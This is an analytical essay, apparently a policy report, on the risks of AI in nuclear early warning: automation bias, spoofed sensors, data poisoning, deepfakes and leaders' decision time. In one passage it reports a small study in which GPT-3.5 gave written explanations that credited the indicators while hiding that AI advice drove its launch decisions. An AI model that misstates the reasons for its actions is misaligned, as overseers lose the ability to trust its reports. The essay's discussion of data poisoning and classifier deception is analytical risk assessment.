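Ding and Jiang support their claims about over-trust with a psychology chapter and a press report, neither of which concerns nuclear warning. Patricia Hardré's 2015 chapter, "When, How, and Why Do We Trust Technology Too Much?", from a book on emotions, technology and behavior, gives plausible reasons for over-trust but no basis for estimating how often a trained officer would accept a false missile warning.

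The press report is Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine of Lavender, an AI system that, according to his sources, the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. Operators told Abraham they contributed almost nothing beyond approval and treated the machine's output as if it were a human decision. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts.

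If the operators' accounts are accurate, Lavender shows that soldiers can treat a required human approval as a formality even when lives depend on it. But their job was very different from a warning officer's. They approved targets all day under pressure to produce more, and their mistakes harmed other people. A warning officer might see one serious alarm in a career, and a mistake could kill the officer's own family. That should make the officer more careful, but an officer who has never faced a serious alarm also has no practice in rejecting one.

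In both jobs, however, the person often has no quick way to check the machine. Petrov had one in 1983, because he believed a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. An officer whose only information comes through the AI has no comparable check, however careful that officer is.

### What experiments show about over-trust

Several experiments give better evidence than Lavender, though none tested serving warning officers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested when 9,000 adults in nine countries would rely on advice from an AI system or a human during a military-themed identification task.

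How much people relied on AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's overconfidence, and how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested or trained also mattered.

If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could leave them worse off than no course. But Horowitz and Kahn sampled the general public, and their participants risked nothing by being wrong. An officer might also know a lot about missile warning and little about AI, or the reverse.

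But in a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They drew on research in fields such as aviation, where trained professionals monitor automated systems. Ding and Jiang don't cite the review, but it is probably the best evidence for their claim about over-trust.

An experiment in an undergraduate thesis comes closest to Petrov's situation. The author asked 113 people to respond to five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Participants had 1 minute and 45 seconds per crisis to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but the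 author had manipulated the assessment.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One AI group saw reasonable assessments every time, while the other saw the AI make one glaring mistake by rating a low-risk crisis as highly dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators didn't point to high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

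| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with no earlier mistake | 31.4% |
| AI with one earlier mistake | 9.1% |

These percentages are 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. With groups this small, good AI advice in the earlier crises could plausibly have raised the launch rate by as little as 5 percentage points or as much as 40. If two of those 11 people had not launched, the difference from the group without AI would no longer have been statistically significant.

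The design has other limits. Two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the main result comes from a single crisis. No group received the same bad advice from a human expert, so participants might have trusted a human who had been right before just as much. They were also deciding whether to strike first, which differs from deciding whether to believe that missiles are already on their way.

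Real officers would presumably take the decision more seriously than people answering a survey. But they might also have years of good experience with their system, whereas the participants' experience was limited to four crises, and the system might draw on thousands of indicators, too many to read in time. The thesis is therefore decent evidence that this kind of over-trust can happen, but weak evidence of how common it would be in a warning center.

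The thesis's most useful result is that a single earlier mistake by the AI seemed to remove automation bias. Commanders could easily reproduce this by making the AI fail during training. Ding and Jiang similarly recommend well-trained crews who pay attention to minor accidents and rehearse emergencies in simulations. Parasuraman and Manzey's review is a reason for caution, because the thesis tested people soon after the mistake, while an officer might have to remember the lesson for years.

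### How much damage over-trust could do

Suppose a warning system produces f serious false alarms a year, and its operators accept a fraction q of them as real. The operators then report f × q false alarms a year up the chain as attacks. AI could lower f by filtering out glare and interference, but raise q by making operators trust the system more. The danger grows if q rises by a larger factor than f falls.

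A good filter would also leave operators with far fewer chances to learn that the system can be wrong. If a serious false alarm happens once every ten years on average, an officer who serves for five years has about a 40 per cent chance of experiencing one. If AI removes nine in ten of them, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

As a rough estimate, suppose that officers who have seen a false alarm accept 9 per cent of later ones, while officers who haven't accept 31 per cent. These rates come from the thesis, and real ones could be very different. On average, officers would accept about 22 per cent of false alarms before the filter and 30 per cent after it. They would pass about 0.003 false alarms a year up the chain, down from about 0.022. Over-trust would reduce the filter's benefit by only about 4 per cent, so the filter would still be well worth having.

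Even if officers accepted everything the system reported, only 0.01 false alarms a year would go up the chain, less than half the original number. Over-trust alone is therefore not enough to support Ding and Jiang's conclusion. The system must also perform poorly, and their argument is much stronger where they can show that it does. If AI removes no false alarms, any increase in officers' trust means that more of them go up the chain.

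This calculation assumes that AI adds no false alarms, which may be too optimistic. A model that reads both the satellite and the radar data could make the same mistake about both, and an adversary could learn to fool it. Officers used to an excellent system would struggle to notice such errors.

### Qi's argument that AI is nested in the whole system

The calculation also assumes one machine and one group of officers. But in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the hardest problem is AI "embedded" at many points in complex loops of people and machines, rather than a machine that presses the button or decides for a leader. In the Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), Qi's word is 嵌套, which is closer to "nested".

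For example, a president who is wary of AI and refuses to consult it might still depend on several AI systems by trusting staff who are less wary. The officer briefing the president might have used a language model to summarise the evidence, which might include a radar picture that another model had assembled from data that a third had filtered. Qi warns about leaders who rely too heavily on AI and also about those who rely on "AI-supported organizations or personnel".

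A long chain of people can be much less protective than it looks if they all rely on the same AI output. Suppose five people must each confirm a warning, and each would accept a false one 30 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, only about 1 in 400 false alarms gets past all five. If they all read the same misleading AI summary, the figure could be close to 30 per cent, though the records would still show five confirmations.

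The undergraduate thesis shows, in a small test, how one machine's mistake can pass through another. It gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model chose to launch when it had no AI assessment. After a series of good assessments, GPT-3.5 chose to launch in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, the written explanation attributed the decision to the indicators and didn't mention the AI's advice.

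An officer who read that explanation would think a second system had looked at the raw evidence and reached the same view. Both models are now very old and ten runs is a small sample, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The result still shows why engineers would need to trace where each assessment came from instead of relying on a model's own account of its reasons.

Qi gives no example from a real nuclear system and doesn't identify where AI has entered, so nobody can test the claim directly. The claim is still plausible, because the American system alone has more than 200 programs, and a supplier could add AI to one of them without anyone thinking of it as a nuclear decision. Qi concludes that governments have to manage the whole life cycle of military AI, across many departments. That seems right, but it gives diplomats very little to write into an agreement or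 check in another country.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, an essay for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network in Seoul, Jiang (2026) also cites a study from King's College London. Jiang reports that advanced AI models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulated crises.

In that February 2026 study, Kenneth Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The 95 per cent is the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one intended for the battlefield. This result is weaker than Jiang's summary suggests, because each game has two players and many turns. If each player had a 10 per cent chance of using such a weapon on each turn, about 96 per cent of 15-turn games would include at least one use.

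Payne's result is still unwelcome, since the models used nuclear weapons on one turn in ten, but it has little to do with early warning. The models were making deliberate choices in a war game, where the rules and the opponent can strongly affect how far a player escalates. They weren't judging whether a radar track was real, and there were no officers who might have trusted them too much.

A more basic objection starts from the AI Frontiers argument that governments are unlikely to hand nuclear decisions to machines. If that is right, a language model's behavior with full control of an arsenal is a poor guide to the actual risk.

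The objection doesn't fully refute the study, because a model can influence a launch without having the power to order one. If planners drafted options with a language model biased toward escalation, a tired commander might accept them. This would be a version of Ding and Jiang's argument about inherited bias that doesn't require developers to be hostile to China. How much it matters depends on whether armed forces use language models this way in nuclear planning, and there is no public evidence that the United States or China does.

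### Sun on bans and red lines

Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and warning systems unrealistic, and wants China and the United States to assess the risk at each step instead. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun 2026) first made this case in May, the month the two countries' presidents met in Beijing.

Sun cites only secrecy, the difficulty of verification and the lack of trust to explain why a ban is unrealistic, but there are other good reasons. The United States already uses rule-based AI to combine warning data, so a ban would require it to remove working software or agree with China on a definition of AI that excludes that software. Inspectors would then have to search some of the world's most secret computers for forbidden code. A ban would also rule out combining an AI filter with an independent radar, which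 could make warnings more reliable.

Sun doesn't carry out the step-by-step assessment, but the evidence on automation bias suggests that assessors could ask, at each step, whether the person has information that didn't pass through the AI, enough time to use it, and some experience of the AI being wrong. A filter that removes solar glare could do fairly well on this test, because operators can keep the unfiltered images and engineers can replay old recordings. A model that merges satellite and radar data into one score would do badly unless officers could still see each sensor's report. A summary written for a president would probably do worst, because a president with a few minutes to decide can check almost nothing.

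One possible red line would bar any single model from interpreting data from both kinds of sensor. Neither government could verify that the other was following the rule, but each would have a reason to follow it anyway, because breaking it would make its own warnings less trustworthy.

Sun also wants to extend the principle of human control to other nuclear powers and other weapons. The English edition refers to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential". The Chinese edition is more specific and mentions conventional strategic weapons that combine deterrent power with great destructive force. Sun admits that the two sides would have to discuss which weapons this covers. They haven't yet settled what the principle means even for nuclear weapons.

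### What human control means

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) notes that Biden and Xi's understanding of November 2024 echoes a joint document that France, Britain and the United States had submitted in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty process. China therefore accepted a formula close to one that Western governments already used. The formula covers only the final decision, while most of the AI that Ding, Jiang and Qi worry about would be used before that decision.

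Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI must never supplant human *judgment* in the authorization or execution of a nuclear launch. This is slightly more demanding than requiring human control, because it would rule out a leader who keeps control of the weapons but approves a recommendation without thinking about it. But the standard still applies to the launch decision, and a leader can exercise excellent judgment on the basis of a false warning.

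Jiang's essay of May 2026 gives human control a different purpose, which is to prevent unauthorised decisions by other people or machines and so secure the national leadership's absolute control of nuclear weapons. This is the "never" in the American formula "always/never". Such control would stop a rogue officer or a malfunctioning program from launching, but not a leader who gives a valid order because an AI system was wrong.

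Jiang clearly sees that a human in the loop is not enough, because the same essay calls for other safeguards, including parallel systems that avoid a single point of failure, more testing, algorithms that people can understand, and kill switches. Parallel systems are the most relevant to false warnings, since they could give an officer a second assessment that doesn't come from the same software. Jiang also wants the two governments to discuss how each defines and maintains human control.

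In September 2026, Jiang went further and asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The proposal appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, where Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings each gave their own country's perspective. According to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang fears that both countries could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Jiang also proposed explicit red lines, including one to prevent AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

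The concern about identical language is well founded. Two countries could each say truthfully that they maintain human control, one because an officer reviews every sensor report and the other because its president gives the final order. Each might then assume that the other had the same safeguards.

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* traces it to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British NGO, and finds no consensus on how much control is enough. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* takes the word "meaningful" as a sign of broad agreement that a human who simply approves a machine's suggestions is not sufficient. Ding and Jiang have the same worry about nuclear decisions.

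A term designed for weapons doesn't transfer easily to a warning system. A person can control a drone by deciding whether it fires, but a filter for satellite data doesn't fire anything, and nobody could review every reading it discards. The international talks on autonomous weapons haven't helped much, and Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* observes that they have focused noticeably less on the nuclear risks of AI that supports decisions.

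American officials also prefer other words. Qi explains that a Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" lets the level vary between systems, which is sensible for engineering but leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. "Meaningful" at least implies a minimum, though nobody has agreed on what it is.

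Experts in the dialogue between Brookings and CISS found early on that a lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other (Brookings, 2025). They responded by writing parallel American and Chinese glossaries (Brookings, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*), which show where the two sides differ without resolving the differences. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the Chinese experts had begun to define meaningful human control, a concept missing from the Americans' terminology.

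Some Western writers would also apply the principle earlier in the chain, closer to where AI could produce or pass on a false alarm. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* lists agreements on human involvement in early warning among measures that might interest both Washington and Beijing. But an agreement that only required a person to be present would have the same weakness as the existing one, because that person might approve everything.

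A better definition could be based on how well people perform. Each government could insert convincing false warnings into its exercises and count how many its officers reject, with and without AI. Neither would publish the results, but they could agree to run such tests and compare methods, which would fit Jiang's proposal to share good practice on nuclear safety. Officers who know they are in an exercise may be more suspicious than usual, so the results would probably overstate their performance. Engineers would also have to keep the false warnings out of the live warning computers, since the 1979 alarm began with data from a training exercise.

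## Spoofed sensors, poisoned data and deepfakes

Chinese experts describe several ways an adversary could produce a fake warning that officers can't catch. It could spoof a radar or satellite by feeding it false signals. It could poison the data that an AI model learns from or relies on, so that the model produces wrong results. It could also forge a recording of a foreign leader and let it reach another government through intelligence or the media.

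### Why deception differs from random error

Natural causes rarely fool a satellite and a radar at once, but an adversary who knows that the two must agree will try to fool both. The chance that both are fooled then depends on how often someone tries and how often the attempt works.

Even rare attempts at deception could cause more false alarms than all natural errors combined. In the illustrative system with an AI filter on the satellites and an independent radar, a confirmed alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real. Suppose someone tries to deceive that system once a century and has a 5 per cent chance of fooling both sensors. This would add 0.0005 false alarms a year, about 50 times as many as natural causes produce, and a confirmed alarm would be only about 16 per cent likely to be real. Better filtering of natural glare would barely change that figure.

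An adversary can also time a forgery for a crisis, when leaders are more likely to believe an alarm, whereas glare is no more common in a crisis than at other times.

Deception also makes test results much less informative. Engineers who replay old sensor recordings learn how often a model fails on natural signals. A model that misreads one natural signal in a million would score very well on such a test, but an adversary who found that signal and learned to reproduce it could make the model fail every time.

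*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, criticizes most research for listing the weaknesses of nuclear command systems without asking when anyone would exploit them. Much of the Chinese writing also omits this question.

### False signals at the sensor

Ding and Jiang make the boldest claim about sensors. They write that an enemy could forge radar signals, jam orders and mislead sensors, and that this could even cause an AI system to launch an unnecessary nuclear attack. They make the claim in one sentence, without a footnote or an example. It also fits poorly with the rest of their argument, which assumes that a person keeps the formal power to launch. They probably mean that a deceived system could convince a commander to give the order.

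An attacker trying to spoof a system like the American one would have to make satellites report launches that never happened, and then radars report missiles on matching paths. The false attack would have to be large, since Petrov dismissed five missiles as too few, and stay convincing while officers at different sites compared reports by telephone. Few governments could attempt this, and perhaps none could do it reliably.

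The main safeguard is that the two sensors are independent. If a single AI model combined their readings, an attacker might have to fool only one sensor and the model.

Radar deception is much older than AI, however. In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Keeping AI out of a warning system would therefore not protect it from forged signals.

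AI adds a kind of error that people wouldn't make and may not anticipate. Researchers have fooled image classifiers in the laboratory many times. In 2017, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle, although any person could see it was a turtle. The team had full access to the classifier, and an attacker would not normally have such access to a secret military model. Secrecy is only partial protection, though, because a trick that works on one model sometimes works on another.

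This evidence shows that classifiers can be brittle, but not that anyone could deceive a missile warning system. Ding and Jiang cite no case of a spoofed nuclear warning system, and nobody caused the three famous Cold War alarms on purpose. A government that discovered such a deception would have good reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

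Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working under unusual conditions or deliberate interference. Ding and Jiang mention robustness only as a problem for arms inspectors, because they think a robust system might hide its real intentions and capabilities. They seem to confuse a system that resists deception with one that deceives. If forged signals could cause an American launch against China, China should want American warning systems to be as robust as possible.

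### Data that an adversary corrupts or arranges

According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, the July 2021 commentary in PLA Daily warned that an adversary who understands how an AI model weighs information could lead it to a wrong conclusion by exposing some facts and hiding others.

Engineers usually use "data poisoning" more narrowly, to mean tampering with the examples a model learns from. An attacker needs access to the data to do this, perhaps through a contractor. Wehsener and colleagues consider contractors an attractive target because many have poor digital security. The defender can control who handles the data and keep a clean copy.

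An adversary could use the method described in PLA Daily without breaking into any system, and all the data the model receives could be accurate. Suppose a model treats the movement of mobile missile launchers as a sign of a coming attack. An adversary could send the launchers out to look threatening, or keep them in their garrisons while preparing to attack with submarines. A clean copy of the training data wouldn't help, because nobody has altered any data. The defender would need sources the adversary hadn't thought to control, and analysts who knew which data the model's output had depended on.

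Wehsener and colleagues say the major danger of combining many data sources is that analysts and policymakers see only the result. They can't tell which data produced it, or whether someone manipulated those data to mislead the system.

*Sun Tzu Versus AI* (Tangredi, 2021), an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine Proceedings, argues that AI has not fundamentally changed the contest between information and deception in war. It warns that commercial AI often cannot cope with deceptive data, and recommends investing in sensors that can handle such data and rebuilding military AI to military standards. These measures would help more with forged signals than with the method described in PLA Daily, because even a perfect sensor would report the launchers that an adversary deliberately displays.

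Selective display is a much bigger threat to models that predict an attack than to those that detect one, because an adversary can choose whether to move launchers but can't fire a large missile without producing heat. Detection models are still somewhat vulnerable because they were probably trained partly on the adversary's own missile tests, and the adversary decides how those tests look.

A false prediction could still make a false alarm more dangerous. If misleading information causes a model to overestimate the likelihood of an attack a thousandfold, and a leader believes the estimate, evidence about a thousand times weaker will seem enough to justify retaliating. A country that displays its launchers to deter an attack could unintentionally make its rival more likely to mistake the next glitch for a real attack.

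Dong Ting of Tsinghua's CISS describes a slower kind of data poisoning in the Chinese edition of the June 2026 CISS collection. Dong suggests that future influence campaigns may mainly target machines instead of people. Low-quality material posted online today could reappear years later in an AI assistant's answer as authoritative background on Taiwan or trade.

Dong is writing about public opinion, but the argument also applies to an official who asks an AI assistant for background during a crisis. Because AI can produce false material faster than it can be deleted, Dong wants both countries to publish authoritative records in a form machines can easily read. This would give models better sources, though each government would presumably publish its own version of any dispute.

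### Forged voices and videos

In October 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote in the journal Information Security and Communications Privacy about deepfakes, which are convincing recordings made or altered with AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, they imagined someone faking audio or video of senior civilian and military leaders and leaking it to another country's intelligence service. This could cause misperception and strategic misjudgment in a crisis.

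A leak is a clever way to deliver a fake recording, because intelligence services expect important secrets to arrive from unofficial sources. The forger would still need a believable story about where the recording came from, and its content would have to fit everything else the service knew. Analysts would be suspicious of a recording in which a general appears to order an attack if that general's forces stayed at their normal readiness.

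Byman, Gao and colleagues observe in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any actor in a conflict can now generate realistic audio, video and text of an opponent's political and military leaders.

In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) worries that a deepfake could reach a president more directly, on a phone, without passing through the analysts who might have caught it. President Trump sees deepfakes this way and sometimes reposts them. Dumbacher, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that an American president can legally order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

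A deepfake could mislead officials who are checking whether a warning is real, although it couldn't produce a confirmed warning alone, because a video can't make a missile appear on radar. Dumbacher says officials may look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news to judge whether an attack is plausible. A forged declaration of war, released at the right moment, could remove the kind of doubt that led Petrov to reject the 1983 alarm.

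The public cases are much less dramatic. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. It also describes how AI-generated half-truths obscured the view that India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, had of each other during their conflict in May 2025.

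These cases show that forgers will imitate senior officials, including in wartime. None of them involved a nuclear warning, and spreading a fake among the public is much easier than convincing a government that has other sources of information.

### Forgeries made in minutes

Dong argues that deepfakes often do harm before anyone can establish the truth. A convincing video takes minutes to make, while forensic analysis takes days or weeks. China and the United States distrust each other so much that, within hours, either may interpret a video of unknown origin as an organised operation by the other. It would be almost impossible politically for a leader to tell an angry public to wait for the results of an investigation.

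This comparison is a little too pessimistic, because people can expose a fake without forensic work. Zelensky rejected the 2022 deepfake in a video of his own on the day it spread. This approach works if the person in the recording can respond quickly and the audience trusts the response.

A denial from a rival is hard to trust, because a government preparing an attack would also deny it. The denial would be more credible if other evidence supported it, for example if the rival's missiles and bombers were visibly at their usual readiness.

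Dong takes the hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode an important letter from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and first used it officially during the Six-Day War of 1967. Dong believes the hotline several times gave leaders a few hours in which they didn't have to react, though it settled none of the underlying disputes between the two countries.

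China and the United States could similarly agree to spend a few hours checking a suspected AI forgery with each other before responding to it. Dong never mentions nuclear warning, but the proposal is sensible for the days before a warning, when a false video could make leaders more inclined to believe an attack was coming. It couldn't help once a warning had arrived, since an intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour.

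In the same collection, Qi proposes a channel for checking dangerous AI-related anomalies. Each side would use it to report any signs that someone had disguised the event, and together they would establish what had happened without deciding who was to blame. This limit is useful because it may take much longer to identify who made a forgery than to recognise it.

Dumbacher also wants better crisis communication and says Washington and Beijing have no hotline, but their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. The Chinese side has declined calls at tense moments, including after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A new line would have the same problem unless both governments agreed in advance to answer it.

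Dong also proposes that the two countries make their content labels compatible, so that each could tell where an AI-made video came from and whether someone had changed it. But a forger could avoid tools that add labels, so a missing label would prove little until most genuine recordings carried one.

Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, trusts institutions more than digital fixes. This seems right for nuclear decisions, because an intelligence service that refuses to pass on a recording without a second source is protected even against a perfect fake.

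### Who would want to fake an attack?

A country with nuclear weapons has very little reason to convince its rival that it has launched them, because the rival might retaliate. If China made American warning systems show a false Chinese attack, for example, it could provoke the United States into attacking China. The governments most able to deceive a warning system therefore have the most to lose by doing so. Ding and Jiang never explain why an enemy would take this risk.

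A third party might try to make two nuclear powers fight each other, which Cold War strategists called catalytic war. Huang Zhong, a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, applies this idea to AI in *智能武器* (2020), an article on intelligent weapons. Huang writes that hackers and terrorists may see nuclear arsenals as new targets, and that third parties may use AI-assisted intrusions to set nuclear powers against each other. If investigators then blamed the wrong attacker, the consequences could be catastrophic.

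Huang supports the claim about third parties with a 2019 article by Mark Fitzpatrick in the London journal Survival, making it another Chinese warning that came from Western writing. Su and Yuan found that Chinese authors clearly knew the Western debate, which already covered corrupted data and cyber manipulation that could mislead leaders or encourage a first strike.

Third parties have a stronger motive but much weaker means. A terrorist group would find it extremely hard to forge matching satellite and radar signals that appeared to come from another country's missile fields, but could make a video much more easily. The possibility of third-party deception therefore makes deepfakes considerably more worrying, but lends much less support to Ding and Jiang's claim about sensors.

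A nuclear power has better reasons to deceive its rival's sensors, such as protecting its own missiles. Ding and Jiang say that China is developing new capabilities to weaken an opponent's nuclear-related surveillance, command and communications, and they list electronic warfare among the areas where it has made breakthroughs. They present this as a response to the American threat to China's second-strike capability.

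China might therefore interfere with American sensors in a crisis solely to hide its mobile launchers. American officers could conclude from the strange readings that an attack was beginning. This seems a more realistic way for deception to cause a nuclear war than a deliberately faked attack, because both sides would be acting on real motives. The article warns about misleading sensor data but also recommends capabilities that could produce it.

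### Hiding a real attack

An attacker has an obvious reason to hide a real strike, as the British did by dropping foil over Hamburg. Wehsener and colleagues report that the Chinese military has worried about an undetected attack since China's split with the Soviet Union, and that this worry makes it particularly likely to use more AI in early warning. Saalman similarly finds that Chinese analysts worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms.

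The two-sensor rule gives less protection against spoofing, because someone can prevent a confirmed warning by deceiving only one sensor. Faking an attack still requires deceiving both.

| Rule for confirming an attack | To fake an attack, deceive | To hide an attack, deceive |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | Either sensor | Both sensors |
| Both sensors must agree | Both sensors | Either sensor |
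| One AI model interprets both | The model | The model |

The table is simplified, because officers who saw a large attack on one sensor wouldn't ignore it just because the other showed nothing. They could raise the alert while they investigated. But a government that plans to launch before impact might lose its chance to do so during the investigation. A country that fears missing an attack therefore has a reason to avoid a strict two-sensor rule, even if its engineers understand the rule's benefits.

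If a single model handled both the satellite and the radar, a skilled attacker could exploit the same weakness for either purpose. Separate models would remove that shared weakness, but a government would still have to decide what to do when the two disagreed.

### Leaders who stop believing true warnings

An adversary could also gain by making warnings less believable. If real attacks are very rare, causing ten times as many false alarms as usual would make each alarm only about a tenth as likely to be real, so officers would have good reason to take the next one less seriously. The adversary wouldn't need perfect forgeries, and might even want the victim to discover the fakes.

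This strategy is risky because one of the false alarms might convince somebody, and the victim could learn from each attempt and fix the weakness. It makes most sense for an adversary who is already planning to attack.

Losing trust in sensors does less harm in a country with a secure second-strike capability than in one that depends on launching before impact. The second country has more reason to panic, and might spread out its missiles or loosen control over them, which its rival could easily mistake for preparations to attack.

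People can also stop believing true information because they know fakes exist. A liar can then dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Wehsener and colleagues apply the term to attackers who poison an algorithm's data, and say the result could be paralysis as well as unintended escalation.

### What an American exercise found

Wehsener and colleagues gathered their evidence from interviews, workshops and a table-top exercise, in a project sponsored by the US State Department. In the exercise, participants, including senior American officials and AI researchers, discussed how to advise a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Successive rounds introduced AI systems that combined data, supported decisions and selected targets, and one round covered attacks on decision support.

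Data poisoning was a major fear among participants. They often asked how they could know that an adversary hadn't already corrupted their systems, and they worried most when policymakers relied on one system that combined many data streams. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but others asked whether that was technically possible. Officers in a real warning center would have only minutes, so they would need a simpler fallback, such as the separate sensor displays, ready beforehand.

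The participants also trusted human sources more than AI and discounted its output, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. They discussed the danger that policymakers would distrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

The different results can be reconciled. Unlike the people who over-trusted the AI in the undergraduate thesis, the officials and researchers in the exercise had not already received a series of good recommendations from an AI, and they had come to discuss the risks of AI. Officers who used a reliable system for years would probably trust it more, and Wehsener and colleagues suggest that distrust may fade with familiarity. An adversary could fool officers who trust the system too much or discredit it among those who already doubt it.

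The exercise is good evidence of what informed Americans feared in 2023, but much weaker evidence of how a real crisis would go, because the systems were fictional and the published findings don't include the number of participants who held each view. It also did not test whether anyone could poison a real warning system. The AI researchers present influenced the discussion by asking technical questions that policymakers alone might have missed.

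The technical participants preferred to treat an AI system's output as a hypothesis that someone must check, instead of using the system to confirm a hypothesis. A model could then alert officers to a possible launch, but they wouldn't count its agreement with another warning as confirmation. An attacker who fooled the model would still have to fool whatever the officers used to check its output.

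### Banning AI from warning, or waiting

Dumbacher goes further and argues that AI should be kept out of early warning, command and control because the risks of hallucination and spoofing outweigh the benefits. AI could still help with cybersecurity, office work and simple tasks such as switching on backup power. This proposal is close to the complete ban that Sun considers unrealistic.

Elsewhere the article is less strict, saying that confirming a launch from satellite or radar data should remain "only partially automated". It also treats spoofing as a flaw inherent in AI, like hallucination. But spoofing, unlike hallucination, requires an adversary, and the two problems need different defences. A ban would remove hallucinations from the warning system, but an adversary could still deceive radar or trick a president by phone.

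Some of Dumbacher's narrower proposals address deception better. Intelligence agencies would track where AI-derived information came from and tell policymakers when data were synthetic or altered. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, already marks its machine-generated reports. Participants in critical national security calls would consider only verified, unaltered data.

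The law could also require time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a nuclear decision. Dumbacher argues that the United States can wait for this because enough of its weapons would survive an attack. A leader who waits for impact can't be tricked into retaliating against a forged attack, because no explosion would follow. China has the same protection as long as it is prepared to absorb a strike before responding, and would lose it by launching on warning.

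## Decision time: whether AI shortens or lengthens it

A leader who will retaliate only after warheads have exploded can take hours to check a warning, but one who plans to launch before they land has only the missile's flight time, minus the time needed for detection, assessment and launch procedures. Several Chinese experts warn that AI will leave leaders less time to think. Ding and Jiang also recommend AI for China's own warning system, arguing that it would give leaders more time. Adding up how long each step takes helps to test both claims.

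### The time budget

For a country that wants to retaliate before impact, the time its leader has to deliberate is

flight time − detection and reporting − assessment − sending the order − preparing and firing the missiles

If the result is negative, the country can't fire in time, whatever its leader decides.

Flight time depends mainly on distance. A ballistic missile on the path that takes the least energy needs about 32 minutes to cover 10,000 km, roughly the distance from the American missile fields to China's silos. It needs about 15 minutes to cover 3,000 km, which might be the distance to Beijing from a submarine in the Philippine Sea. These figures come from orbital mechanics on a simplified Earth, so real flights would differ by a few minutes. A missile on a lower path would arrive sooner.

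For detection, the table below uses the Pentagon's figure of up to four minutes for a Chinese satellite alert to reach a command center.

Radar takes much longer to confirm a distant launch, because the Earth's curvature blocks its view of the missile for most of the flight. A missile from the American fields would rise above the horizon of a radar near the Chinese silos only about 10 minutes before impact, or 22 minutes after launch. The submarine's missile starts much closer, so a radar near its target could detect it about four minutes after launch.

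China has published no times for the remaining steps. The table assumes four minutes for people to assess the evidence, three to send an order and five to prepare and fire. It also assumes that AI could cut the assessment to one minute.

| Minutes | Land-based missile, satellite alert only | Land-based missile, radar confirmation | Submarine missile, radar confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 32 | 32 | 15 |
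| Launch to alert or confirmation | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Assessment by people | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the order | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Preparing and firing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the leader | 16 | −2 | −1 |
| Left if AI assesses in one minute | 19 | 1 | 2 |

If sending the order and firing took five minutes in total instead of eight, every result would rise by three minutes, but the leader would still have very little time in the cases with radar confirmation.

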